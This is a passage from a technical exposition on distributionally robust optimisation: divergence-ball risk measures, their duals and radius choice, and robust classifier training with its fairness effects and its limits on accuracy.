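because the average of w² is 1 plus the chi-square divergence. The smallest such bound over t is the worst-case expectation at every radius. The worst-case weights are proportional to the excess of the loss over t, and losses below t get no weight. At r = 4 the best t is 1, and the bound is 1 + √5 · √9.8 = 8.

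The requirement that weights be non-negative also restores monotonicity. At r = 1 the simple formula is the mean plus one standard deviation, which gives the free ticket a higher risk than no ticket. But the distribution under which the ticket never wins has a divergence of only 0.11, so it is in the ball. The correct worst-case expectation is therefore 0, the same as for no ticket.

The chi-square ball of radius 1/α − 1 contains every distribution under CVaR's cap, because w² averages at most 1/α when w never exceeds 1/α. EVaR's ball in turn contains the chi-square ball, because relative entropy is at most the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-square divergence. At α = 0.2, the running example scores 7.5 under CVaR, 8 under the chi-square measure and 8.91 under EVaR.

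The differences are larger for rare events. Under a chi-square ball, an event's probability can rise from p to at most p + √(rp(1 − p)). At r = 4, a probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.064, compared with 0.005 under the cap and 0.32 under the relative-entropy ball. A probability of one in a million can rise to 0.002, compared with 0.15 under relative entropy. The chi-square ball therefore gives a finite worst-case expectation for the losses that exceed x with probability 1/x³. At r = 0.01 this expectation is 1.5 + √0.0075, or about 1.59, whereas every relative-entropy ball gives infinity.

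### The total-variation ball

The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It is the φ-divergence with φ(s) = |s − 1|/2. Suppose Q may use only outcomes that are possible under P, and let M be the largest of their losses. The worst distribution at radius r takes probability r from the smallest losses and moves it all to M. The probability that stays in place covers the worst fraction 1 − r of the original outcomes, so

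worst-case expectation = r · M + (1 − r) · CVaR at tail fraction 1 − r.

At r = 0.1, the worst case replaces one of the zeros in the running example with a second loss of 10, which raises the expected loss from 2 to 3. The formula gives the same result. The worst nine outcomes average 20/9 and contribute 0.9 × 20/9 = 2, and the largest loss contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1.

No distribution in the ball has a higher expected loss. If Q is at distance r from P, the two share probability 1 − r, and Q places its remaining probability r where the loss is at most M. Rescaled to total 1, the shared part has a likelihood ratio to P of at most 1/(1 − r), so its expected loss cannot exceed CVaR at 1 − r. The resulting bound on Q's expected loss is smaller when Q is closer to P.

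This score depends heavily on the single largest loss, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. Raising that loss from 10 to 20 raises the score at r = 0.1 from 3 to 5. If losses have no upper limit, the score is infinite at every positive radius. If Q may put probability on outcomes that P rules out, M becomes the largest possible loss, so the data no longer determine it. Kuhn and colleagues explain that whether Q can do this depends on how fast φ grows. The penalty for putting probability on an outcome that P excludes is finite under total variation but infinite under relative entropy and chi-square.

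The distance does have a natural interpretation for corrupted data. If a fraction r of the records come from an arbitrary source, the recorded distribution lies within total variation r of the clean one. (Such outliers cause trouble for robust classifiers.)

### One formula for every divergence

The convex conjugate of φ is

φ*(y) = sup over s ≥ 0 of { ys − φ(s) }.

Imagine an adversary who earns y for each unit of likelihood ratio placed on an outcome and pays φ(s) for a ratio of s. Then φ*(y) is the most the adversary can make there. No ratio earns more than the maximum, so wy ≤ φ(w) + φ*(y) for any w and y. Setting y = (L − t)/λ, multiplying by λ and averaging under P gives

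E_Q(L) ≤ t + λD(Q) + λE_P[φ*((L − t)/λ)],

where D(Q) is the divergence of Q from P. Inside the ball D(Q) is at most r, so every t and every λ > 0 give an upper bound on the worst case. The general dual states that the best of these bounds is exact:

sup of E_Q(L) over D(Q) ≤ r = inf over λ > 0 and t of { t + λr + λE_P[φ*((L − t)/λ)] }.

As before, λ is the price of divergence, and t is the multiplier for the constraint that probabilities add up to 1.

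According to Kuhn and colleagues, Ben-Tal and co-authors developed this duality in 2013 for discrete reference distributions, and Shapiro extended it to general ones in 2017. *Distributionally Robust Variance Minimization* (Birrell, 2020) uses a version that excludes distributions outside the support of P. It requires only mild conditions, namely that the radius is positive, φ is finite on an interval that extends to both sides of 1, and the negative part of the loss has a finite mean under P. Equality then holds even when both sides are infinite.

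Dommel and Pichler (2020), in *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence*, place stronger conditions on φ, which must be finite for every s ≥ 0 and grow faster than linearly. This excludes total variation and CVaR's cap, but it lets them describe the worst-case distribution. Its likelihood ratio is the slope of φ* at (L − t)/λ, if t and λ make the weights average 1 and the divergence equal r. For relative entropy, φ* is exponential and so is its slope, which produces exponential tilting. For chi-square, the slope of φ* is a straight line cut off at zero, as in the table above.

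For the worst-case expectation to equal the largest loss, the radius must be at least (1 − p)φ(0) + pφ(1/p), where p is the probability of that loss under P. This is the divergence from P when all probability is moved onto the largest loss. In the running example, this minimum radius is 9 for chi-square and log 10 for relative entropy.

The formula reproduces the earlier results. For CVaR, φ is zero up to 1/α and infinite above, so the adversary picks the largest permitted ratio when y is positive and zero otherwise. The last term becomes E_P[(L − t)+]/α, and letting λ shrink to zero removes λr, so CVaR is the minimum over t of the remaining two terms. For relative entropy, the expression is t + λr + λ(E_P[exp((L − t)/λ)] − 1). The minimizing t makes the expectation equal to 1, so t is the entropic risk ρ_λ(L) and the last term vanishes. Minimizing ρ_λ(L) + λr over λ then gives EVaR.

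| Ball | φ(s) | φ*(y) | Worst-case expectation | What the loss needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on likelihood ratios | 0 up to 1/α, infinite above | y/α for y > 0, otherwise 0 | CVaR at α | A finite mean |
| Relative entropy | s log s − s + 1 | exp(y) − 1 | EVaR at α = exp(−r) | A finite average of exp(L/λ) for some λ |
| Chi-square | (s − 1)² | y + y²/4 for y ≥ −2, otherwise −1 | Mean + √(r · variance) until a weight reaches zero | A finite second moment |
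| Power of order k > 1 | (sᵏ − ks + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)) | (z^(k/(k − 1)) − 1)/k, where z is the larger of 1 + (k − 1)y and 0 | As for chi-square, with another power of the excess over t | A finite moment of order k/(k − 1) |
| Total variation | abs(s − 1)/2 | The larger of y and −1/2 for y ≤ 1/2, otherwise infinite | r · largest loss + (1 − r) · CVaR at 1 − r | An upper limit |
| Reverse relative entropy | s − 1 − log s | −log(1 − y) for y < 1, otherwise infinite | No simple closed form | An upper limit |

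The last column follows from the growth of φ. A steeper φ penalises large likelihood ratios more heavily, so φ* rises more slowly and the worst case is finite for heavier tails. A power divergence of order 3 needs only a finite moment of order 1.5, while one of order 1.5 needs a finite third moment. As the order of the divergence falls towards 1, the divergence approaches relative entropy and the order of the required moment grows without limit. Dommel and Pichler show that, for the divergences they study, the worst case for a non-negative loss is either finite at every radius or infinite at every positive radius, so choosing a smaller positive radius cannot make an infinite worst case finite.

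### A fixed price and the optimised certainty equivalent

If the price λ is fixed and nothing caps the divergence, the same argument gives

sup over Q of { E_Q(L) − λD(Q) } = inf over t of { t + λE_P[φ*((L − t)/λ)] }.

The right-hand side is an optimised certainty equivalent, one of a family of risk measures that Ben-Tal and Teboulle developed from 1987 and treated at length in 2007. Someone who faces the loss L can accept a sure loss of t now and leave L − t to chance. The function v(x) = λφ*(x/λ) measures their displeasure at the remaining loss, and they choose t to minimise the sum of t and the expected value of v(L − t).

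*Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) lists CVaR and entropic risk as examples. With the chi-square divergence, the best t is the mean, and the score is mean + variance/(4λ) as long as no weight turns negative. For the running example at λ = 2, the score is 2 + 1.15 = 3.15.

The choice of t distinguishes these measures from ordinary expected utility. If the reweighted probabilities don't have to add up to 1, t disappears and the score is E_P[v(L)], the expected displeasure. That score generally violates the shift rule. Letting the person choose t restores the rule, because adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to the best t.

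Jin and colleagues use one divergence to define the risk measure and another to define a ball of alternatives to P over which they maximise it. They point out that the two divergences have to match. For example, entropic risk is finite only for light-tailed losses, so the robust entropic risk is infinite if the ball contains even one heavy-tailed distribution.

### From a risk measure back to its set

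Someone who already uses a coherent risk measure ρ may want to know which errors in P it guards against. The answer is the set of all distributions Q with E_Q(L) ≤ ρ(L) for every loss L. Sometimes this set is a simple ball. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that every weighted average of the mean and CVaR comes from a floor and a cap on the likelihood ratio. A floor of a and a cap of b give

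a · mean + (1 − a) · CVaR at tail fraction (1 − a)/(b − a).

With a floor of 0.5 and a cap of 3, the tail fraction is 0.2, and the running example scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 4.75.

Other coherent measures do not correspond to any single divergence ball. A divergence ball treats equally likely outcomes as interchangeable, so its score depends only on the distribution of the losses. The largest household average from the earlier example is coherent, but no divergence ball can reproduce it, because swapping two people between households can change its value.

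Even measures that depend only on the distribution need not come from a ball. Kusuoka proved in 2001 that any such coherent measure is the largest of a collection of weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail fractions. Each average is equivalent to ranking the outcomes by loss and giving larger weights to larger losses. For example, the worst-case weights for chi-square at r = 2.3 are equivalent to averaging the CVaRs at tail fractions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 with weights 0.25, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.3, which gives 6.6.

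Dommel and Pichler show that a divergence ball allows every rising sequence of weights w that averages 1, subject to the single constraint that φ(w) averages at most r. A general coherent measure can constrain the weights in several ways at once.

Consider 0.2 times CVaR at 0.1, plus 0.3 times CVaR at 0.3, plus 0.5 times CVaR at 0.5. On ten equally likely outcomes, this measure gives the largest losses the likelihood ratios 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and gives the rest zero. The running example scores 5.6. Any ball with the same scores would have to contain these ratios, and it would have to exclude both of the following:

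- Distribution A, with ratios 4, 2.5, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. If two outcomes lose 1 each and the others lose nothing, the measure gives 0.6, but A can give 0.65.
- Distribution B, with ratios 2.375 four times and 0.5 once. If four outcomes lose 1 each, the measure gives 0.9, but B can give 0.95.

We pool the twenty ratios of A and B, zeros included, and compare them with two copies of the original ratios, which are 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and five zeros. For every k, the k largest ratios of A and B add up to no more than the k largest in the two copies. A standard inequality for convex functions then implies that, for any φ, A and B together have at most twice the divergence of the original ratios. At least one of them must therefore be in the ball, which is a contradiction. A ball limits only the total divergence, so a smaller contribution at one rank leaves room for a larger one at another, which the average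 of three CVaRs does not allow.

### A radius for sampling error

If P is the empirical distribution of n independent observations, the radius can come from ordinary statistics. With a chi-square radius of z²/n, the worst-case expectation is

mean + z · (standard deviation)/√n,

the usual upper confidence limit for the true mean. For one-sided 95% confidence, z is 1.645. Treating the running example as ten observations gives a radius of 0.27 and a limit of 3.58, although ten skewed observations are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. With a thousand observations in the same proportions, the radius is 0.0027 and the limit is 2.16.

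The confidence limit works even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. With continuous losses it always does, because the ball contains only distributions on the observed values. The limit only has to cover the expected loss, which requires a much smaller ball than covering the true distribution. With ten possible outcomes, a ball needs a radius of about 16.9/n to contain the true distribution with 95% confidence, compared with 2.7/n for the expected loss alone. The larger radius would make the margin over the mean two and a half times as large.

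Other divergences need a different constant. For a smooth φ whose slope at 1 is zero, Gotoh and colleagues show that the worst-case expectation at small radii is approximately mean + √(2r · variance/φ″(1)). Since φ″(1) is 2 for chi-square and 1 for relative entropy, the relative-entropy radius should be half the chi-square radius, or z²/(2n).

Kuhn and colleagues describe sharper results. Lam showed in 2019 that balls in reverse relative entropy, with radii shrinking like 1/n, give the least conservative upper bound for a fixed error probability as n grows. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong proved similar guarantees for a broader class of divergences in 2021. If the radius r stays constant, the probability that the bound fails falls roughly like exp(−rn), which soon gives far more protection than most people would want against sampling error alone.

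The same approximation connects these balls with variance regularisation, which minimises the mean loss plus a penalty for variability. Duchi and Namkoong established the link for chi-square balls in 2019. The worst-case version is easier to optimise. If the losses are convex, so is any average of them with non-negative weights, and so is the largest of those averages, but the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation may not be convex.

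Suppose a decision x leads to a loss of x² or 1 with equal probability. The mean plus twice the standard deviation is 1.5 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 1 at x = ±1, so it is not convex in x. The corresponding chi-square ball, of radius 4, contains every distribution on the two outcomes. Its worst-case expectation is the larger of x² and 1, which is convex and never exceeds the largest loss. At radii of 1 or less, the worst-case expectation equals the mean plus the square root of the radius times the standard deviation for every x, because the probability weights that give this formula are all nonnegative.

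### A radius for real change

If the concern is a change in the population, the radius should stay fixed as n grows, because more data about last year's patients do not make next year's patients more similar to them. The radius must instead be chosen from knowledge of the change. Jin and colleagues make a similar distinction for capital requirements, which often start from a model specified by a regulator or a bank. The set must then be large enough to cover errors in the model, however much data went into it.

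A chi-square radius is easier to judge when compared with the divergence of a subgroup or a shift in the mean. A subgroup with share p of the population has divergence 1/p − 1 from the whole, so a radius of 1 covers every subgroup that makes up at least half the population, and a radius of 4 covers every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by one standard deviation produces a divergence of about 1.72. An analyst can also use the divergence between past years as a guide if the next change is likely to resemble earlier ones.

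A small sample from the new population is more informative. Mo and colleagues fit treatment rules for a range of set sizes on the original data, then use a sample of 50 new patients to choose the set size. Choosing this one number takes far less data than fitting a rule to the new population from scratch.

For non-negative losses, Dommel and Pichler prove that doubling the radius at most doubles the worst-case expectation. This bound helps when only a rough guess of the radius is available.

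### Worst-case sensitivity

Gotoh and colleagues argue against choosing a radius by confidence level or by tuning for average performance. A 95% level has no particular connection with good decisions, and tuning for the average ignores robustness, which is the reason for using a worst-case expectation. They also argue that any improvement in average performance on new data is likely to be small. They propose measuring robustness directly by worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case expectation grows as the set expands from P alone.

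The formulas below give the increase over the mean for small sets. Gotoh and colleagues use twice the total-variation distance as their radius, so the table converts their result:

| Uncertainty set | Increase over the mean | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square ball of radius r | √r · standard deviation | 3.03√r |
| Total-variation ball of radius r | r · (largest loss − smallest loss) | 10r |
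| Cap of 1 + ε on likelihood ratios | ε · (mean − smallest loss) | 2ε |
| Share ε of CVaR at α = 0.2, the rest the mean | ε · (CVaR − mean) | 5.5ε |

A cap just above 1 raises almost every probability by the same small factor and takes the added probability from the best outcomes. The increase in expected loss therefore depends on how good those outcomes are, even though CVaR normally concerns the largest losses.

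This can reverse a robust method's recommendation. Gotoh and colleagues simulated a seller who buys units at 2 and sells them at 10, pays a penalty of 4 for each unit of unmet demand, and cannot resell leftovers. Demand was usually modest but occasionally very high. The order with the lowest average cost was 24 units. A chi-square ball of radius 3.4 raised the order to 44, which reduced the large losses from unmet demand, while a cap of 1.45 lowered it to 18, which increased those losses.

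They recommend looking at the distribution of losses under the ordinary solution and choosing a set whose sensitivity depends on the tail that causes concern. They then plot mean cost against sensitivity for different radii. For the seller, a chi-square radius of 0.228 reduced sensitivity by 10%, from 211 to 190 (the paper gives 7.7%, which does not match its figures), but cut expected profit by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. When robustness reduces profit this much, changing the problem may work better than changing the radius. At an order of 44, an option to return unsold units reduced sensitivity from 186 to 178 without changing expected profit, assuming the supplier sold the option at its expected value.

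A second example used 1,082 months of returns on 30 industry portfolios and minimised the worst-case CVaR at α = 0.1 over several kinds of set. Total-variation sets reduced total-variation sensitivity with the least loss of performance, and caps did the same for their own sensitivity. Chi-square sets came between them on both measures. This supports choosing a set by the sensitivity one wants to reduce, but which sensitivity matters depends on how P is likely to be wrong.

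The sensitivities also have different units, so 10 for total variation and 2 for the cap do not mean that the total variation set is five times as cautious. They describe only small sets. In the running example, the increase in the score for a cap just above 1 depends on the mean and the smallest loss, but at a cap of 5 the score depends only on the two largest losses.

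## Training classifiers against reweightings of the data

For a fixed list of losses, finding the worst-case weights takes little more than sorting the losses. But the losses of a classifier, which assigns labels to inputs such as photographs, change throughout training, so the weights must change too. Developers usually train classifiers by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the parameters with the smallest average loss on the data. A rare group contributes little to that average, so the classifier may perform badly on it. Distributionally robust training instead minimises the worst-case expected loss over a divergence ball. This gives more weight to a rare group with large losses, but it does not always improve the classifier's accuracy on that group.

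### From worst-case weights to a training step

Let L_i(x) be the loss on example i of a classifier with parameters x, and let Q* be the worst-case distribution at the current x. The gradient of the worst-case expectation is the average of the gradients of the individual losses, weighted by Q*. Q* also shifts as x changes, but it already maximises the expected loss, so these shifts have no first-order effect. Each training step therefore has three parts:

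1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the loss on each.
2. Find the worst-case weights for those losses.
3. Average the gradients with those weights and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

On a batch with the ten losses of the running example, ERM weights every gradient equally. CVaR at α = 0.2 uses only the gradients of the two largest losses, while a chi-square ball of radius 1 uses all ten, with weights that rise with the loss.

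For CVaR, one could instead minimise over x and the threshold t together, as Rockafellar and Uryasev did for portfolios. Their objective is an ordinary average over examples, so a single random example gives an unbiased gradient. But only examples with losses above t affect the update of x, and their gradients are multiplied by 1/α, so the steps become erratic when α is small. The dual for the chi-square ball also divides by λ, which can be close to zero, and researchers who tried to minimise it this way found that the method did not converge.

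### Why a small batch understates the worst case

The average loss of a random batch is, on average, the average loss of the full data. The worst-case expectation lacks this property. With a batch of one example, that example gets all the weight whatever its loss, so the procedure reduces to ERM. For larger batches drawn with replacement from the running example, CVaR at α = 0.2 comes out as follows:

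| Batch size | CVaR of the batch, on average | Shortfall from 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 5.89 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 6.47 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 7.15 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 7.39 | 0.11 |

In about a third of batches of five, the largest loss is 2 or less. All the weight in such a batch goes to examples that get no weight in the worst-case distribution for the full data.

Minimising the dual formula on each batch separately allows the threshold t to differ between batches, whereas the full data require a single t. This extra freedom can only lower the average of the minima, so the batch estimates are, on average, no higher than the full-data value.

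Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, worked out how large this bias can be. For losses between 0 and B and batches of n examples, their bounds are, up to constant factors:

- B/√(αn) for CVaR;
- B√((1 + r)(log n)/n) for a chi-square ball of radius r;
- B²/(λn) for a chi-square penalty with price λ.

The bias for CVaR depends on αn, the number of batch examples in the tail, rather than on the batch size alone. Losses that take only two values come close to all three bounds. If the quantiles of the loss change smoothly, the bias falls like 1/n for all of these objectives. In the running example, the losses jump from 2 to 5 exactly where the worst fifth begins, so the bias falls more slowly, by a factor of about √10 when the batch grows from 50 to 500.

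### How many gradients it takes

Levy and colleagues then counted how many gradients of individual losses an algorithm needs to come within ε of the smallest possible worst-case expectation when losses are convex. The table omits constants and logarithms, and N is the number of training examples:

| Method | CVaR at α | Chi-square ball of radius r | Chi-square penalty with price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
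| Use all the data at every step | N/ε² | N/ε² | N/ε² |
| Minimise over x and t together | 1/(α²ε²) | No guarantee | 1/(λ²ε²) |
| Levy and colleagues | 1/(αε²) | r/ε³ | 1/(λε²) |
| Fewest that any method can guarantee | 1/(αε²) | At least r/ε² | 1/(λε²) |

ERM needs about 1/ε² gradients. At α = 0.01, the new method therefore needs about a hundred times as many for CVaR in the worst case, and the joint minimisation about ten thousand times as many. Neither figure depends on N, which makes batches attractive for large data sets.

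The counts in the third row rely on a bias correction called multilevel Monte Carlo. The algorithm splits a batch in half and subtracts the average of the two half-batch gradients from the gradient of the whole batch. On average, this difference equals the change in the gradient from doubling the batch size. The algorithm usually makes this comparison for a small batch and occasionally for a much larger one, and divides each difference by the probability of choosing that size. Starting from batches of 10, it can match the average gradient of a batch of 5,120 while using about 100 examples per step on average.

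In two experiments by Levy and colleagues, the correction made the steps so noisy that plain batches of a suitable size converged faster. One experiment used 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, mixed with 600 typed digits. The other used 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet. In both, they took features from an already trained neural network and fitted only a linear classifier on top. They measured training by the logarithmic loss, −log of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

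To come within 2% of the best objective, using all the data at every step took 9 to 16 times as many gradient evaluations as the best batch size on the digits, and 27 to 36 times as many on ImageNet. With a chi-square penalty on ImageNet, batches of 5,000 reached that threshold in 16.5 minutes, while the full-data method took 380 minutes.

Batches of 50 were usually large enough, although the bias formula suggests they should do badly. Levy and colleagues measured the bias and found it as large as predicted, but the parameters that minimised the batch objective also nearly minimised the full one. This is probably because the bias was similar for all the parameters the algorithm visited, and subtracting a constant from an objective does not change where its minimum is.

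On new digits, robust training reduced the loss of the worst subgroup, usually the typed nines, by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM. That subgroup's accuracy improved only slightly, and average accuracy did not visibly fall. On ImageNet, the loss in the ten worst classes fell by 5% to 10%, and accuracy in those classes rose by about four percentage points. Average accuracy fell by about one point, and average loss rose by up to 10%. The training did not use subgroup labels, but Levy and colleagues used them to choose the size of the uncertainty set.

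### Retraining on the users who stay

A group that gets poor results from a product may stop using it, which leaves less data about that group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies a service that retrains on its current users in every round. In each round, a fixed number of new users join, and the fraction of a group that stays is smaller when the group's loss is higher.

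One of their examples has two groups, located at −1 and 1. The service announces a number x, each user's loss is their squared distance from x, and a fraction exp(−loss) of each group stays. When the groups are equal in size, ERM gives x = 0, every user's loss is 1, and 37% of each group stays.

Suppose chance makes one group 1% larger than usual and the other 1% smaller. ERM moves x to 0.01 in the larger group's direction, which lowers that group's loss and raises the other's. After the next round the imbalance is about 1.1%, and it keeps growing by roughly a tenth per round while it is small. Eventually x reaches the larger group's position. The smaller group then has a loss of 4, and fewer than 2% of its users stay each round.

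A chi-square ball of radius 4 prevents this as long as each group makes up at least a fifth of the users. The ball then contains each group's distribution, so the worst-case expectation is the larger of the two group losses. Its minimum is at x = 0 whichever group is bigger. Both groups keep 37% of their users and gain equal numbers of new ones, so the imbalance shrinks by almost two thirds per round.

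Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/p − 1)² to cover every group with a share of at least p. For p = 0.2, this is 16, while the radius from the previous section, 1/p − 1, is 4, so their choice is more cautious than necessary. They also prove that groups keep their shares over time if the worst-case expectation stays low enough, a condition they admit is hard to verify in practice.

The training method fixes a threshold t, minimises the average of ((L(x) − t)+)², and searches for the best t. In a simulation with two clusters of points, the best linear classifier for one cluster was right only half the time on the other, but a different linear classifier worked well for both. ERM found this classifier at first, but in most of ten runs the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

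For their second test, they trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets with varying shares of African-American English and Standard-American English. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers retyped tweets with the help of one of the systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and reported whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues used 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, but left the majority slightly worse off.

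This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The workers were assigned tweets in one dialect or the other, regardless of which dialect they used themselves, and nobody left the service between rounds. Their comments also suggest that they valued completions of slang more than those of common words, so their satisfaction did not follow the training loss exactly.

### Why accuracy may not improve

Accuracy corresponds to the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Suppose a classifier gives every input a fixed label and is wrong on a fraction e of the examples. The expected loss under Q is the probability that Q gives to those errors. A cap of 1/α lets it rise to e/α at most, and it cannot exceed 1, so

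CVaR = min(1, e/α).

CVaR therefore ranks these classifiers as average error does until the error rate e reaches α, and equals 1 from then on. At α = 0.1, CVaR is 0.4 and 0.5 for error rates of 4% and 5%, and 1 for both 10% and 30%.

Two classifiers for a population with a 4% minority illustrate a limit of CVaR. Classifier A is wrong for 5% of people in each group. Classifier B is wrong for everyone in the minority and right for everyone else. B has the lower CVaR at α = 0.1 (0.4 against 0.5 for A) because its overall error is 4% rather than 5%. B's CVaR is well below its error in the minority because CVaR at this α gives no guarantee for groups smaller than a tenth of the population. Lowering α to 0.04 extends the guarantee to the minority, but both classifiers then have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR still gives no reason to choose A over B.

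Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the same problem affects every φ-divergence ball. The proof uses the fact that equally likely examples are interchangeable, so a classifier's score depends only on how many errors it makes. To compare two error rates, we can therefore assume that the worse classifier makes all the errors of the better one plus some others. If the better classifier's score is below 1, its worst-case distribution leaves some probability on the examples it labels correctly, and convexity lets us spread that probability evenly over them without increasing the divergence. The extra errors then have positive probability, so the worse classifier's score is higher.

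Developers don't train directly on the 0–1 loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Hu and colleagues therefore also study the smoother losses developers use instead. They show that a stationary point of robust training, where the gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The worst-case weight rises with the loss, so multiplying each gradient by its weight has the same effect as making the loss steeper.

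Minimising the entropic risk of the logistic loss at λ = 1 is the same as minimising the average of a steeper loss, the exponential loss. Let m be the margin of a prediction between two labels, positive when the predicted label is correct and larger in magnitude when the classifier is more confident. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), so its entropic risk is the logarithm of the average of 1 + exp(−m). Minimising this is the same as minimising the average of exp(−m), which is the exponential loss. An example with m = −5 has about 7 times the logistic loss of one with m = 0, but about 148 times the exponential loss.

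A steeper loss can lead to a different classifier when the model is too simple to fit every group well, as with the single straight line in the two-cluster simulation. Hu and colleagues prove that this difference disappears if the model can represent any function and P is known exactly. For the common losses they study, some robust solution then gives each input its most probable label under P, as ERM does. Robust training may still improve a minority's accuracy in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. The theorem is also consistent with the digits experiment, where the worst subgroup's loss improved far more than its accuracy.

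### Choosing a classifier at random

The formula min(1, e/α) assumes that each example has a loss of exactly 0 or 1. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this assumption by choosing at random among several classifiers for each prediction, so an example's expected loss can be any number between 0 and 1.

They imagine five classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of the examples, with no overlap. Each has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If each prediction comes from one of the five chosen at random, half the examples have a 20% chance of a wrong label and the other half have none. The average error is still 10%, but CVaR is only 0.2. Randomising cannot make CVaR worse at a given average error e, because expected losses never exceed 1 and weights never exceed 1/α times their original value, so CVaR is still at most min(1, e/α).

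This example makes randomisation look better than it is, because a majority vote among the same five classifiers would be right every time. Randomisation is more useful when some errors are unavoidable and different classifiers make them on different examples. Even then, it spreads the risk of error without necessarily reducing the number of people who receive a wrong label. Zhai and colleagues also warn that people could exploit randomisation, for instance by resubmitting a credit card application until a favourable classifier is selected.

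Their algorithm trains the classifiers one after another. It weights each example in proportion to exp(η × the number of earlier classifiers that misclassified it), where η is a step size. This is exponential tilting with the accumulated errors as the loss. After training, a linear programme finds the mixture of classifiers with the smallest CVaR on validation data. Developers can change α later by solving the programme again, without retraining the classifiers.

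On criminal-justice records and three image collections, the mixture had a lower CVaR than ERM on test data when α was small. When α was large, the programme put nearly all the weight on the ERM classifier, and the two methods performed similarly. Training 30 classifiers took only three to six times as long as ERM because each one started from a partly trained model. But the mathematical guarantee requires at least 500 classifiers to bring CVaR within 0.1 of its target on 50,000 examples. Lowering the tail error also reduced accuracy in the majority group.

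### Networks that fit every example

Modern neural networks are often flexible enough to fit all their training data. If every training loss is zero, the expected loss is zero under every reweighting, including the worst one. Zhai and colleagues cite 2020 work by Sagawa and co-authors that makes this objection to robust training. The logarithmic loss never reaches zero, but if every example's loss is at most 0.001, so is every weighted average. The objective then cannot be used to tell a network that will do well on new members of a minority from one that has memorised those in the training data.

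Reweighting the examples during training may not change the final network. A linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples shows why. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input, so if training starts from zero, the final parameters are a weighted sum of the inputs, whatever weights the algorithm used. Only one such sum fits every target exactly, because the difference between two of them would be a combination of the inputs that is orthogonal to every input, and so must be zero. If ERM and robust training both fit the data perfectly, they therefore produce the same model. This argument does not settle what happens in deep networks, because they are not linear.

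Robust training can help more when the training losses stay well above zero, for example because of regularisation, early stopping or a simpler model. Experiments by Levy and colleagues are consistent with this. On the digits, the linear classifier made fewer than 100 training errors, and robust training barely changed the worst subgroup's accuracy. On ImageNet it made more than 100,000 training errors, and robust training raised accuracy in the worst classes by about four points. The two data sets differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

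### Wrong labels and rare large losses

A mislabelled example has a large loss when the classifier is good, because the classifier gives the wrong label a low probability. If that probability is 0.001, the logarithmic loss is 6.9, compared with 0.1 for a correct label given a probability of 0.9. As training improves the fit to the other examples, the mislabelled ones make up a growing share of the tail of the loss distribution.

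If 1% of examples are mislabeled, CVaR at α = 0.05 can give them 20% of the total weight, and CVaR at α = 0.01 can give them all of it. A chi-square ball of radius 4 can give them 21%. The steeper loss found by Hu and colleagues is another way to describe this sensitivity to wrong labels.

Zhai and colleagues describe an algorithm called DORO that ignores a fraction of the highest losses in each batch. If we discard the largest loss in the running example, CVaR at α = 0.2 falls from 7.5 to 3.67. This is the right correction if the loss of 10 was a recording error, but if it belonged to a member of a poorly served minority, discarding it removes the protection that robust training was meant to provide. Hashimoto and colleagues raise the same difficulty, since an adversary can create examples that look like a minority with high losses. Distinguishing bad data from a real minority therefore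 requires information beyond the losses.

Outliers can also mislead a robust method when every observation is genuine. Jin, Laeven and Lam compare two decisions in *A New Distributionally Robust Optimization Model Based on Maxiance Regularization*. The first usually loses between 5 and 7, but with probability 0.05 it loses 25 more, so its mean loss is 7.25. The second loses anything from 1.85 to 12.85 with equal likelihood, so its mean loss is 7.35. In a sample of 1,000 losses from each, the first had a slightly higher mean, 7.47 against 7.45, and a higher standard deviation, 5.96 against 3.2. For a small radius, a φ-divergence ball adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, so it favors the second decision even more than ERM does, although the second has the higher true mean loss.

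Their alternative adds a multiple of the "maxiance", which is half the average distance between two independent draws. The maxiance was 1.70 for the first decision and 1.85 for the second, so any multiple above about 0.13 corrects the mistake. An outlier of size M with a small probability p contributes roughly M√p to the standard deviation but only Mp to the maxiance, so rare outliers affect the maxiance much less.

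The mean plus one maxiance is the expected value of the larger of two independent draws, which is 3.38 in the running example. It is also a worst-case expectation whose weights depend on each example's rank and never exceed twice their original value. A mislabelled example's influence can therefore at most double, however large its loss, but the same limit applies to examples from a minority group.

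Whether the second decision was a mistake depends on the aim. Its mean loss is higher by 0.1, but it never loses more than 12.85, while the first sometimes loses over 30. Someone using robust optimisation to get a better estimate of the mean should prefer the first decision, but someone who fears large losses might reasonably choose the second.

### Reweighting known groups

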